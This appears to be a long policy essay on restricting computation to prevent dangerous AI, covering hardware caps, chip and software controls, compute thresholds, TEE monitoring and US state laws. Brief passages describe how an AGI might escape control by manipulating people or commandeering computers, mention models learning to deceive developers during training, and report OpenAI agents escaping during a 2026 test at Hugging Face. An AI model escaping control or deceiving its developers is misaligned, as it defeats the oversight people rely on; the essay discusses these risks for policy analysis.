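| Raspberry Pi 4B, a hobby computer | 4 GiB | 13.5 billion | Unknown; thousands together are probably dangerous |
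| Typical phone, 2026 | 8 GiB | 1 trillion | |
| Typical laptop, 2026 | 16 GiB | 1 trillion | |
| IBM's Watson (2011) | 16 TiB | 80 trillion | Probably dangerous |

A typical phone has eight times the memory and about a thousand times the speed allowed under the licensed limit. It has 16,000 times the memory and 100,000 times the speed allowed under the unlicensed limit. Almost every smartphone and laptop now on sale would therefore be illegal, even for people with a licence.

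Cogliati derives the lower limit from what an AGI would need to escape human control. It might manipulate people, which takes fluent language, or manipulate its surroundings, which takes some ability to simulate them. It might also take over other computers and use them for either purpose. A computer too small for fluent language or useful simulation should therefore be safe. The Commodore 64 is too small for either, since it has only 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) of memory. A plain list of 10,000 English words takes up 75,880 bytes, and a simulation that records the start and end states of 1,000 molecules needs 72,000 bytes.

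To assess 512 KiB of memory, Cogliati notes that language programs commonly represent the meaning of each word with a list of at least 100 numbers. At one byte per number, 512 KiB has room for about 5,000 words, a quarter of a typical person's vocabulary. A program can also use a floppy disk as slow memory, so Cogliati adds two 720 KiB disks. The total is 1,952 KiB, just under the 2 MiB that he considers very likely to be safe.

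He sets the licensed limit differently, placing it between the Cray-1, which he considers probably safe, and the Raspberry Pi, which he is unsure about. His only specific argument for it is that 1 GiB and 1 billion FLOP/s would seriously restrict most current AI algorithms.

### How well the numbers hold up

The licensed limit would prevent useful training by current methods on a single machine. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1 GiB is enough to train a model with about 67 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 17 years. But the limit would not prevent inference, because a trained model with 500 million parameters would fit in memory and could produce about one token per second. The licence would therefore also have to control which programs people ran.

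The vocabulary argument for the lower limit doesn't rule out fluent language. Cogliati thinks governments could probably allow small write-once CDs, though he wants more research first. Such a disc holds roughly 200 megabytes, enough for a small trained model such as the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which has 124 million parameters and writes fairly fluent English. A computer within the lower limit could read the parameters from the disc and produce a token about every 25 seconds. It could keep track of only a short passage and wouldn't be dangerous.

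Cogliati also argues that the Cray-1 is probably safe because nobody has created AGI with that much computing power in nearly half a century. But he considers computers as powerful as Watson dangerous because AI methods have improved, even though such computers had existed for more than a decade without producing AGI. The same reasoning could apply to the Cray-1, since methods for small computers could improve too.

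Cogliati is more careful about the risk of linked computers. Since people could combine many permitted machines, he wants the limit to be at least a thousand times lower than the danger level. It would take 80,000 licensed machines to match Watson's speed and about 16,000 to match its memory, so the limit passes his test if Watson marks the danger level. But Cogliati also cites Yudkowsky's guess that human-level AGI could run on a home computer from 1995, or even on a 286, a processor from 1982, if a superintelligence wrote the program. If Yudkowsky is right, the limit fails the test. One of Cogliati's examples of an acceptable home computer, IBM's XT 286, has that 1982 processor.

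The losses would be immense. Cogliati says the basic machine could handle text emails, word processing, small spreadsheets and simple games. He would allow it a 1,200-bit-per-second modem, which would take more than four hours to load a typical modern web page. He admits that computing helps people deal with other dangers, such as climate change, and that a ban would be a hard choice. He would still give up his own computer if this removed the risk of extinction from AI and nuclear weapons.

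Cogliati later raised another problem in *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*. An AGI that avoids harming others probably needs more computing than one that doesn't. If a limit allowed the simplest AGI but not the simplest ethical one, any AGI that people built would be dangerous. Lowering a limit could therefore sometimes increase the risk. A commenter replied that an AGI built without knowing how to make it ethical would almost certainly be dangerous anyway, so lowering the limit would barely reduce safety. This seems right for anyone as pessimistic as MIRI, but Cogliati's point matters more if an AGI built that way has, say, a 10% chance of being ethical.

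### Plan A's fallback for consumer hardware

Plan A's fallback would apply only if the world started producing far more phones and computers. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. The Chinese government might conceivably enlist that many, but it couldn't do so secretly. The estimate is plausible given the figures used earlier. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP within nine months would take about 170 million laptops with no losses, and real losses would be large.

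One argument for limiting ordinary computers is that AI could cause such rapid economic growth that one country or group could quietly obtain the same amount of hardware. The proposal is to act if consumer production is heading for about twice its current level. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s, but an AI-driven boom could make that happen sooner.

Governments could combine two proposed measures. Under cap-and-trade, they would limit the total number of standard chips, and manufacturers would buy and sell permits to make them. Under the second measure, manufacturers could sell unlimited numbers of chips redesigned so that they could not train AI. Scott Alexander thinks redesign is more likely. He says nobody would need a licence for a phone, and that the main cost to consumers would be a temporary tax.

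It isn't clear how the redesign would work. Graphics and AI training both rely on matrix arithmetic, so a chip that could not do this arithmetic would be useless for modern games. Slowing the links between chips might work for data centres, but it would make little difference to laptops that already communicate over the internet. Manufacturers might have to add software that detects and blocks training, and some owners would try to remove it.

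Gaming cards would probably face restrictions first. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes some as potential substitutes for data-centre chips, although US export controls largely exempt these cards. Ordinary devices are also becoming more useful for inference. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) estimates that using idle American laptops and other local devices alongside data centres would immediately add 30% to 40% to the country's AI capacity. Capping production of these devices would reduce this benefit, unlike redesigning them to block only training.

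Plan A's fallback assumes that a dangerous model will still need roughly as much compute as a frontier model does now. If better methods halved that requirement, the effect would be the same as doubling the number of devices, but it would not set off a trigger based on production. This gives the AI Futures Project another reason to prefer progress through larger training runs over progress through better algorithms.

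### Stopping progress in chips

Governments could also stop chips from improving, or ban the production of advanced chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A suggests banning research into more efficient chips during any long pause in AI development, because both better chips and a larger stock of them would speed up the race if the pause collapsed.

Another commenter proposes shutting down the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light or deep ultraviolet light, the older technology behind most of today's chips. Existing processors would wear out without modern replacements, and governments could buy and destroy the most powerful ones. The commenter expects new computers to return to about the level of 2005. A complete ban would probably set them back further, perhaps to the mid-1990s, because chipmakers already relied on deep ultraviolet light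 in 2005. By Cogliati's figures, a good desktop computer in the mid-1990s had about the power of a Cray-1.

A milder moratorium, on new AI chips alone, would spare laptops but still affect weather forecasting, medical imaging and scientific research, which use the same chips. *Additional research for Plan A* discusses a related version of the plan that relies mainly on limiting compute instead of algorithms, and suggests that it would be easier to enforce.

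All these proposals assume that a dangerous model needs many modern chips, though not necessarily as many as today. They would fail if a better algorithm could run on old or worn-out hardware. The AI Futures Project thinks that dismantling the chip supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but sees a danger in secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips could be decisive if nobody else had any, though it would give a country little advantage while licensed companies had millions. The commenter who proposed the dismantling replied that most such chips fail after about five years and the owner could not replace them.

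### Computers that can prove what they run

A less destructive option is to use the time gained by controlling AI chips to develop safer ordinary computers. Each processor would check programs' cryptographic signatures and run only approved programs. It could also contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that keeps data secret while proving to outsiders which program is running. An inspector could then confirm, without seeing the owner's files, that a computer wasn't training a large model.

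This technology isn't ready. The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* finds that current AI systems lack a trustworthy way to verify their use while preserving privacy. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes trusted execution environments (TEEs) as promising but leaves open whether their security assumptions are acceptable. Users have to trust the manufacturer, and attackers can sometimes work out secret data from a chip's timing or power use. The problem is harder at home than in a data centre, because the owner may be the attacker and has unlimited time alone with the machine.

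Supporters point out that iPhones and games consoles already run only approved software. But people choose to buy these devices, and they can still buy computers that run any software. A law that applied the same restriction to all computers would remove that choice, and some authority would have to decide which programs to approve. A milder rule could apply only to AI chips that cost more than about $1,000.

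The plan also depends on having enough time. Some supporters of chip controls think that if governments also restricted progress in chips and algorithms, it would take more than a century before a laptop could train a superintelligence. Critics think that within 10 to 15 years, clusters too small to look like data centres could train today's frontier models.

Most supporters of AI chip controls would wait before restricting ordinary computers. In a discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan argues that sudden breakthroughs that need far less than frontier compute have been rare. Scher and colleagues are more worried about such breakthroughs, so they propose restricting research. The main risk of waiting is that governments may get little warning, because a new training method could spread within days of publication, even though they could see a rise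 in the production of consumer computers years in advance.

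## The case against restricting computation

A third group thinks computation is the wrong thing to restrict, whether in a data centre or on a laptop. People use it for almost everything, so a government that rations it will obstruct many harmless uses and may still miss the dangerous ones. Most people in this group accept some regulation of AI, but want it to cover what people do with AI or the few companies that build the largest models.

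### A computer that runs every program except one

The best-known version of the argument predates today's AI. It comes from *The Coming War on General Computation*, a lecture that the novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) gave to a hackers' conference. A parliament can ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car. But it can't stop bank robbers by regulating wheels, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. Doctorow thinks computers are more like wheels, but lawmakers tend to think of programs as features, like the phone in the car, so "make me a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets" sounds to them like a reasonable request.

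A processor has only a small set of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers, copying a value, or jumping to a different step depending on a result. Every program is a long sequence of these. Such a machine is called Turing complete, meaning that with enough memory and time it can do any calculation that any other computer can. Spreadsheets and games use the same instructions in a different order, so a designer can't remove the instructions one uses without damaging the other. Removing a single instruction achieves little because programs can work around the gap, for example by adding repeatedly on a processor that can't multiply.

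Manufacturers who want to block a program therefore leave the computer fully capable and add software that detects and stops the program. Doctorow calls the result "a computer with spyware", because the blocking works only if the owner can't inspect the added software or switch it off. Sony once put software on 6 million music CDs to prevent copying, and the software concealed its own presence. Doctorow's description also fits the computers that some of the proposals above would restrict to approved programs.

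Doctorow also drew on the history of copyright enforcement, in which each measure created a need for another. A film company that encrypts its films has to hide the key inside the player. Once someone finds the key, the company needs a law against sharing it, and then a quick way to remove it from websites. A 1996 treaty led to laws of this kind, but copying kept getting easier. He predicted that people with more serious worries than copyright would eventually ask for similar controls. He admitted that some future programs would frighten him too, but expected bans on them to fail.

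This argument is about what a computer can do in principle, and it is much weaker where speed matters. The laptop in the earlier example could train a frontier model, but it would take about 3 million years. Copyright enforcement was also harder in one important way, because one leaked copy of a film can supply the whole world, whereas every new frontier training run needs many thousands of chips of its own. A government that limits how many chips someone owns doesn't have to recognise any particular program.

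Doctorow's distinction helps supporters of chip controls, since he accepts that features can be removed from special-purpose machines. A chip with one model's parameters built into its circuits is such a machine, and it cannot train anything. But most AI chips are still programmable and can switch between training, inference and weather forecasting. A government that allowed only some of these uses would need monitoring equipment on the chips or inspectors on site, much as Doctorow predicted. His argument is therefore strong against restrictions on laptops, weaker against rules on how AI chips are used, and weakest against limits on the number of chips.

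### Whether size says anything about danger

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, called compute caps pointless in a November 2023 comment reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog. He compared them with "size caps on databases" and limits on the number of transistors in electronic devices. But he thought that reckless uses of AI and monopolistic behaviour by some language model providers might need regulation.

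The Good Science Project's *Regulating “AI” Is Confusing* (2024) makes similar comparisons at more length. People use words to write sonnets and to hire hitmen, and they use spreadsheets for honest accounts and for fraud. Governments outlaw murder and fraud, and nobody proposes a national body to regulate words. The essay also criticises legal definitions of AI. One US federal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include autocorrect in a 20-year-old copy of Microsoft Word.

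This is a good objection to vague laws, but the Good Science Project concedes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill the governor vetoed, used much narrower definitions. Both relied on training compute, which distinguishes a frontier training run from almost all other computing. A scientific supercomputer that sustained 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly the level of the fastest ones, would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations, and an ordinary business database would never come close to that number.

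The main exception is inference. At 10^15 FLOP per reply, a chatbot that answers a billion prompts a day would use 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. An inspector who knew only the number of operations could not tell this service from a large training run. So a rule on training has to distinguish training from inference as well as measure the amount of computation, which is harder than counting chips.

The size of a training run also doesn't show whether it is dangerous. The Good Science Project compares compute thresholds to policing wire fraud by the amount of electricity that office buildings use. It says legislators chose 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP because they seemed like big numbers. Meta had already trained a Llama model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, and the Good Science Project saw no sign that it could cause a catastrophe. Supporters of a cap can accept all of this. Their limit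 deliberately covers many harmless runs because nobody knows in advance which one will be dangerous. This caution imposes a relatively small burden while only a few companies can afford such runs.

The essay also raises the concern, shared by Cogliati, that a dangerous model might need very little compute. It cites the programmer John Carmack, who has suggested that the code for AGI may be only tens of thousands of lines long. Cogliati concludes that governments should restrict laptops, while the Good Science Project concludes that they shouldn't regulate by compute at all. The concern doesn't really establish either conclusion, because a limit could stop today's very expensive training runs even if someone might one day find a method that needs less compute.

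### Whether thresholds can keep up

Chollet also predicted that compute caps would not "age well", and later developments partly support him. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and improved mainly by training it to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but was almost certainly trained with less than the 10^26 FLOP that SB 1047 would have required for a model to be covered. These models also perform better with more compute at the time of use, which a limit on training compute does not restrict.

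Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is increasingly hard to define. A regulator has to decide how to treat synthetic training data, failed experiments, and models that keep learning after release. In a harder case, a company uses a very large model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a second model with that design while staying below the threshold. States might treat such cases differently, and companies could arrange their work to stay just under the threshold.

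A legislature can answer some of these questions in the law and let an agency revise the rest. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission change its training-compute threshold without a new law. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that governments have the expertise to do this well, and expect training compute to become a worse guide to capability no matter how often officials update the threshold. But they expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold set today, so a threshold is fairly unlikely to miss frontier models. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which fits this expectation.

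How easily regulators can revise a threshold depends on its purpose. If it triggers reporting duties, they will mostly want to raise it so that it doesn't cover small companies as computing gets cheaper, and few people will object. If it is a cap meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach, they will have to lower it as training methods improve, and each reduction will affect more people. Chollet's prediction is therefore a more serious problem for a long pause than for the thresholds now in law.

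### Whether the law should wait for harmful uses

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching group fast.ai, wants governments to regulate the use of AI, not its development. He wrote *Politicians can't change math* (Howard, 2024) in response to a version of SB 1047 that required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability, even if other people changed up to a quarter of its parameters. Howard points out that changing less than 0.1% of the parameters can completely alter a model's behaviour, so no developer of an open-weight model could honestly certify this, just as no microwave manufacturer could promise that its ovens would be safe after any modification.

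Howard would instead outlaw particular uses, such as election interference or discriminatory screening of job applicants. Developers might also be responsible for what people do with an unmodified model. The Good Science Project notes that much of the necessary law already exists. Wire fraud is illegal with or without AI, federal rules require permission to possess certain viruses and toxins, and the Food and Drug Administration assesses medical software.

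Howard is clearly right about the clause in SB 1047. But the same fact gives others a reason to regulate earlier. If nobody can control a model once its developer publishes the parameters, a government that wants to affect every copy has to act before then.

Some harms may occur before a model has any customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a model could learn to deceive its developers during training, that a foreign government could steal a company's secret methods, and that a company could use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. A law about customers' behaviour would not prevent any of these. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a real example of harm at this stage, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Punishing someone afterwards would also be useless if a future model caused human extinction, as MIRI fears could happen.

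Rules on uses can also be burdensome. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that influenced important decisions about people. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A licence for large training runs would directly affect perhaps ten American companies, while a broad law on uses could affect most of the economy.

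### Regulating the largest companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate frontier AI mainly at the company level. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for broadly capable AI models in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. A covered company's duties would extend to all its relevant activities, including its work on smaller models, its internal use of AI and its protection against theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict these duties should be.

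Some critics of restricting computation compare AI companies to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug changes little after it ships, but they supervise whole banks because a badly run bank's products can become dangerous overnight. AI companies resemble banks because they update their models constantly and a failure in one system can affect others. Rules that applied only above a high spending threshold would leave start-ups alone, and legislators can follow a company's budget more easily than its training methods.

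But a spending threshold can also miss important models. The Grok 4 training run cost about half of Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold, so a company that did little other research could have trained a similar model and stayed under $1 billion. If costs kept falling, many smaller companies could eventually do the same. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, largely accepts this. He doubts that governments can control all AI development and wants them to concentrate on the most advanced companies, where new dangers are likely to appear first.

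Ball proposes that private organisations, authorised by the government, certify developers who choose to take part. In return, developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. He accepts that chips are easier for governments to deal with than models because they are physical. But he considers compute controls unsuitable for regulating AI inside the United States, because he thinks it would be senseless to deny computing power to the country's own economy. Someone who wants a pause would disagree with him about whether to limit computing power, however practical the controls were.

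Recent laws combine the two approaches. California's SB 53 defines "large frontier developers" by a revenue threshold of $500 million as well as a compute threshold, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*. New York became the second state with a law on major frontier developers in December 2025. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to LexisNexis' *NY’s New AI Safety Bill & More* (2025). Rules on uses are also becoming more common. The start-up advocacy group Engine counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), and finds that legislators have moved from broad frameworks towards narrower rules on specific products and uses.

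None of these state laws caps training, but a law regulating companies could include a cap, so regulating companies is compatible with limiting compute. Company regulation would work best on well-known companies that publish accounts. A secret government project would have no reason to report its spending, and inspectors would probably have a better chance of finding its chips than of discovering what it spent.

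### Right-to-compute laws

Some opponents have tried to protect computation by law. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. According to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, the law came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank whose board includes the bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov. The law followed a 2023 law that protected cryptocurrency mining.

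Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The definition of computational resources is extremely broad and includes hardware, software, algorithms, networks and machine learning. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

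- making operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure, such as power plants, adopt a risk management policy
- dealing with fraud and deception
- protecting people from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances from data centre buildings

The list isn't exhaustive, so a court could recognise other interests. The Act leaves patent and copyright law unchanged. Its only new safety duty is the infrastructure policy in the first example. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) says that Montana also requires a mechanism for shutting such systems down, but the final text doesn't require one.

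No other state appears to have passed a similar law by December 2026. New Hampshire's House unanimously approved a bill, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), but after a Senate vote in May the bill went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. The Mackinac Center also lists 2026 bills in Ohio and South Carolina. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* adds South Dakota and reports that an Idaho bill did not get past committee. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group, has a model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, that legislators elsewhere can copy.

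Montana's law would not block a national limit on AI chips or a treaty that Congress put into effect. It applies only to state and local government and explicitly does not override federal law. Montana's legislature could also repeal the Act, although a court might still decide that the state constitution protects computing, as legislators claimed in the Act.

The law could matter more if a Montana agency or city tried to impose its own limit. A rule against powerful laptops would almost certainly fail the test. A limit on large clusters of AI chips would have a better chance, particularly since the Act's preamble mentions industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing may endanger the public. But opponents could argue that rules on harmful uses would be less restrictive, so the court would have to consider the same question that divides Howard and supporters of compute controls.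 The parties might also dispute whether training above a legal limit still counts as a "lawful purpose".

### Who could lawfully impose a limit

The US government already restricts exports of AI chips, but export controls don't give it general power over chips that Americans own and use within the country. Congress would probably have to pass a new law before an agency could cap domestic training or make companies give up their chips. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, so owners would probably also seek compensation.

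Even supporters of compute controls expect legal trouble. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) points out that inspectors might see trade secrets or private information. It recommends collecting only what inspectors need to check a company's claims, such as whether a training run exceeded a threshold, and not the training data. It is also unclear how far a government can force a company to help. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone, and Apple challenged its authority in court. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, so the court never settled the question. A law requiring companies to build monitoring into their chips could raise it again.

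Bernabei and colleagues are still fairly optimistic, partly because the largest AI companies had already agreed to share some safety information. They think politics is a bigger obstacle than technology, although Ansari found in a more recent review that many of the monitoring tools still need research. International agreement could be especially slow. The United States first proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's founding statute did not take effect until 1957. France's AI Commission has complained that President Biden's executive order would reinforce American dominance, and countries building their own AI industries may resist limits that preserve other countries' lead.

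US states have some power to restrict computing, but Congress may reduce it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for overriding some state AI laws but exempted rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If Congress passed it, states probably could not enforce a cap on training compute during that time, but they might still be able to limit new data centres.

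## Whether rules on software could stop a large training run

A government unable or unwilling to limit hardware might try to restrict the software that training needs. Some restrictions would make a frontier training run impossible and others would delay it, but many would only require the developer to complete the same paperwork as every other business.

The broadest rules would ban spreadsheets, or any program that a reviewer hadn't approved. Nobody seems to have seriously proposed either as a general ban. They come up mostly as examples of how far software regulation could go, as in Doctorow's imagined request for a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets. They are still useful limiting cases, because a software rule without gaps would have to cover such programs.

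### What a spreadsheet can compute

A spreadsheet formula calculates a result from the numbers in other cells, which is enough to train a small AI model. Some cells hold the parameters. Formulas multiply these by the inputs, add up the results, and then calculate the error and a slightly better set of parameters. Copying the whole block gives the next training step.

In December 2020 Microsoft released a test version of LAMBDA, a feature that lets Excel users define their own functions, including ones that call themselves. Microsoft Research explains that this made Excel's formula language Turing complete, so people can in principle write any computation in it. An earlier demonstration had imitated a simple computer in Excel, but it used a new row for every step and had to stop when the rows ran out.

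The software developer Ishan Anand has even put GPT-2 into a spreadsheet. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT's ancestor GPT-2 jammed into 1.25GB Excel sheet* (2024) reports that anyone can download and run the file. It accepts up to 10 tokens of input, according to Office Watch, and Anand made it to show executives and newcomers how language models work. The file contains parameters that OpenAI had already trained, and its formulas only predict the next token, so it demonstrates inference, not training. Anand used the smallest version of GPT-2, which needs about 2.5 billion operations to process 10 tokens. The 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example needs 40 million billion times as many.

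A spreadsheet that performs 10^8 operations per second would process the 10 tokens in about 25 seconds, but the training run would take 10^18 seconds, or about 30 billion years. The speed is a guess, and Excel's built-in function for multiplying matrices may be faster, but even at a hundred times the speed, the run would still take about 300 million years. A billion computers that split the work perfectly would need about 30 years at the original speed.

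A ban on spreadsheets would have no effect on frontier training, because developers write their training programs in Python and in specialised languages for AI chips. The ban would instead harm offices. Microsoft Research estimates that about ten times as many people write Excel formulas as write programs in C, C++, C#, Java and Python combined.

### How spreadsheets got into AI law

Many laws define AI or automated decisions so broadly that legislators have had to think about spreadsheets. The Technology Policy Institute's *We Need a New Definition of AI* examines the definition in a 2020 US law. That definition covers chatbots only if read generously, and a generous reading also covers video games that generate their own scenery and an online shop's list of items "frequently bought together".

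The California Privacy Protection Agency had a similar problem. Its *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024) covered any technology that processed personal information and used computation to make a decision, replace human judgement or substantially help with it. The draft exempted calculators, databases and spreadsheets, but only if they did none of these things. In the draft's example, an employer who uses spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to dismiss would have to follow the rules.

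The agency later narrowed the definition. Under the final rules, a business uses automated decision technology only if it lets the technology decide without human involvement, according to the National Law Review. The agency also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence, which was no longer necessary according to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). The rules still apply to AI, or a spreadsheet, that processes personal information and makes decisions about people.

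Colorado also revised its exemption for spreadsheets. Its 2024 law exempted them unless they were a substantial factor in an important decision about someone, such as whether to offer a job or a loan (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). *Senate Bill 26-189*, the replacement, exempts spreadsheets that "require human analysis" and don't use machine learning, but it doesn't define machine learning (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The Technology Policy Institute points out that the term can include simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to past data and has been available in Excel for decades. So an employer who ranks job applicants with a fitted line might lose the exemption.

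The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), by contrast, exclude linear regression because people have used it for many years, and also exclude standard spreadsheet software without AI functions. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* calls this second exclusion circular because it amounts to saying that software without AI is not AI. The exclusion may also become less useful, because Microsoft now sells Excel with an AI assistant.

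| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Spreadsheets it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 draft | Replaced | Those that decide something about a person or are a key factor in the decision |
| California, final rules | In effect since January 2026 | Those that decide without human involvement |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Replaced before it took effect | Those that are a substantial factor in an important decision |
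| Colorado, 2026 law | Takes effect in January 2027 | Those that materially influence an important decision and either use machine learning or need no human analysis |
| EU guidelines | Published | Those with AI functions |

California and Colorado mostly dealt with the problem by looking at how people use a program. That works for decisions about jobs and loans, but it doesn't let a government restrict training, because a developer who trains a model isn't yet using it to make decisions about people. The EU guidelines don't cover general-purpose AI models, because other parts of the AI Act do. The California rules would probably affect a frontier developer only as they affect any large employer, for example if it used a spreadsheet to choose whom to dismiss.

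### Reviewing every program before it runs

A ban on running or testing code before a person has reviewed it would affect AI research much more. It would also change nearly all other programming, because developers normally run code first and review it afterwards.

A developer fixing a payroll program, for example, might start by running it to reproduce the error. She changes a few lines, runs it again, and repeats this until it works. She then runs automated tests, which are small programs that compare actual results with expected ones. When she submits the change, a shared server may run thousands more tests. A colleague usually reads the code once these have passed, and so doesn't have to look for mistakes that a computer can find in seconds. Under the ban, the colleague would have to read every unfinished version without test results.

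AI coding agents work in much the same way, only faster. An agent writes code, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code, often many times before anyone looks at the result. If it had to wait for a person each time, it would lose most of its speed advantage.

Finding enough reviewers would be a serious problem. If a developer runs new code 50 times a day and each review takes 10 minutes, she would need a full-time reviewer. An agent that runs new code every minute would keep ten reviewers busy. The rule would also affect people who don't think of themselves as programmers. Excel calculates a formula as soon as someone enters it, so entering one would count as running unreviewed code.

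Frontier research would slow down because it relies on experiments. Before a large training run, researchers test ideas on much smaller models, and most of these tests involve some new code. A researcher whose experiments take two hours might run four in a day, using each result to decide what to try next. If every experiment had to wait a day for approval, she would run one a day, or would have to plan several in advance and learn less from each.

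The large run would still go ahead, because a training program can run for weeks or months without changes once a reviewer has approved it. The 10^26 FLOP example takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s, so a week of review beforehand would add about a quarter to the time. Reviewing repairs during the run would be more expensive, because at $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day even if they are idle while someone reads a correction. But a company that spends $140 million on a run can afford to have reviewers available day and night. Students, charities and small firms can't, so the rule would probably hurt them more than it hurt the companies it was aimed at.

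### What a reviewer can find out

Reviewers would also need to know which programs to reject. If the law told them to reject any program that trains a language model, they would want to automate the check, but no software could apply this test correctly to every program.

The reason is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

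The proof starts from an older result, known as the halting problem, that no checker can correctly tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a new program that reads any program's code and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. The new program runs forever if the checker predicts stopping, and stops otherwise. When the new program is given its own code, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong.

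No checker can always recognise programs that output a trained language model. If one could, it could also be used to find out whether any program P stops, which no checker can always do. One would write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then trains and outputs a language model. The new program outputs a model if P stops and nothing if P runs forever, so checking it would reveal whether P stops.

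Software review is still possible despite the theorem, which only rules out a procedure that is right about every program. A cautious reviewer can reject anything she can't understand. The Linux operating system does something similar with small programs that users want to run inside its core. An automatic checker accepts only the ones it can show to be safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. This is tolerable for a narrow kind of program, but applying the same rule to all software would block a great deal of useful work.

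Reviewers would also have to deal with programs that run other programs. Excel runs whatever formulas its user types, and the standard Python software runs whatever script it receives. If reviewers approved these programs without checking what they run, people could use them to run anything, including a training program. Otherwise, reviewers would have to read every formula and script.

Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to limits on time and quantity. No general method can determine whether a program will ever train a model, but a data centre can stop any program after a given number of operations without knowing what it does. This suggests a much narrower review, in which a law might require approval only for jobs that use more than 1,000 AI chips for more than a week (about 2 × 10^23 FLOP on H100s). Few organisations run jobs of that size, and a reviewer could question the programmers as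 well as read the program. The rule could then prevent a frontier run, but mainly because it would depend on counting chips and hours.

### Training libraries and published methods

A government might instead restrict the software that people use specifically for training. Most researchers rely on a library, a collection of ready-made code for common tasks such as calculating gradients and dividing the work among chips. One of the most popular is PyTorch, which Meta originally developed and anyone can download for free.

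A ban on distributing PyTorch would come too late to stop a frontier run. The companies that train frontier models already have copies, and their engineers could maintain it or write a replacement. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published a program of about 1,000 lines that trains GPT-2 without any such library. Frontier training needs far more elaborate software, mainly to keep many thousands of chips working together, but these companies have mostly written it themselves. The ban would inconvenience university groups and small companies much more.

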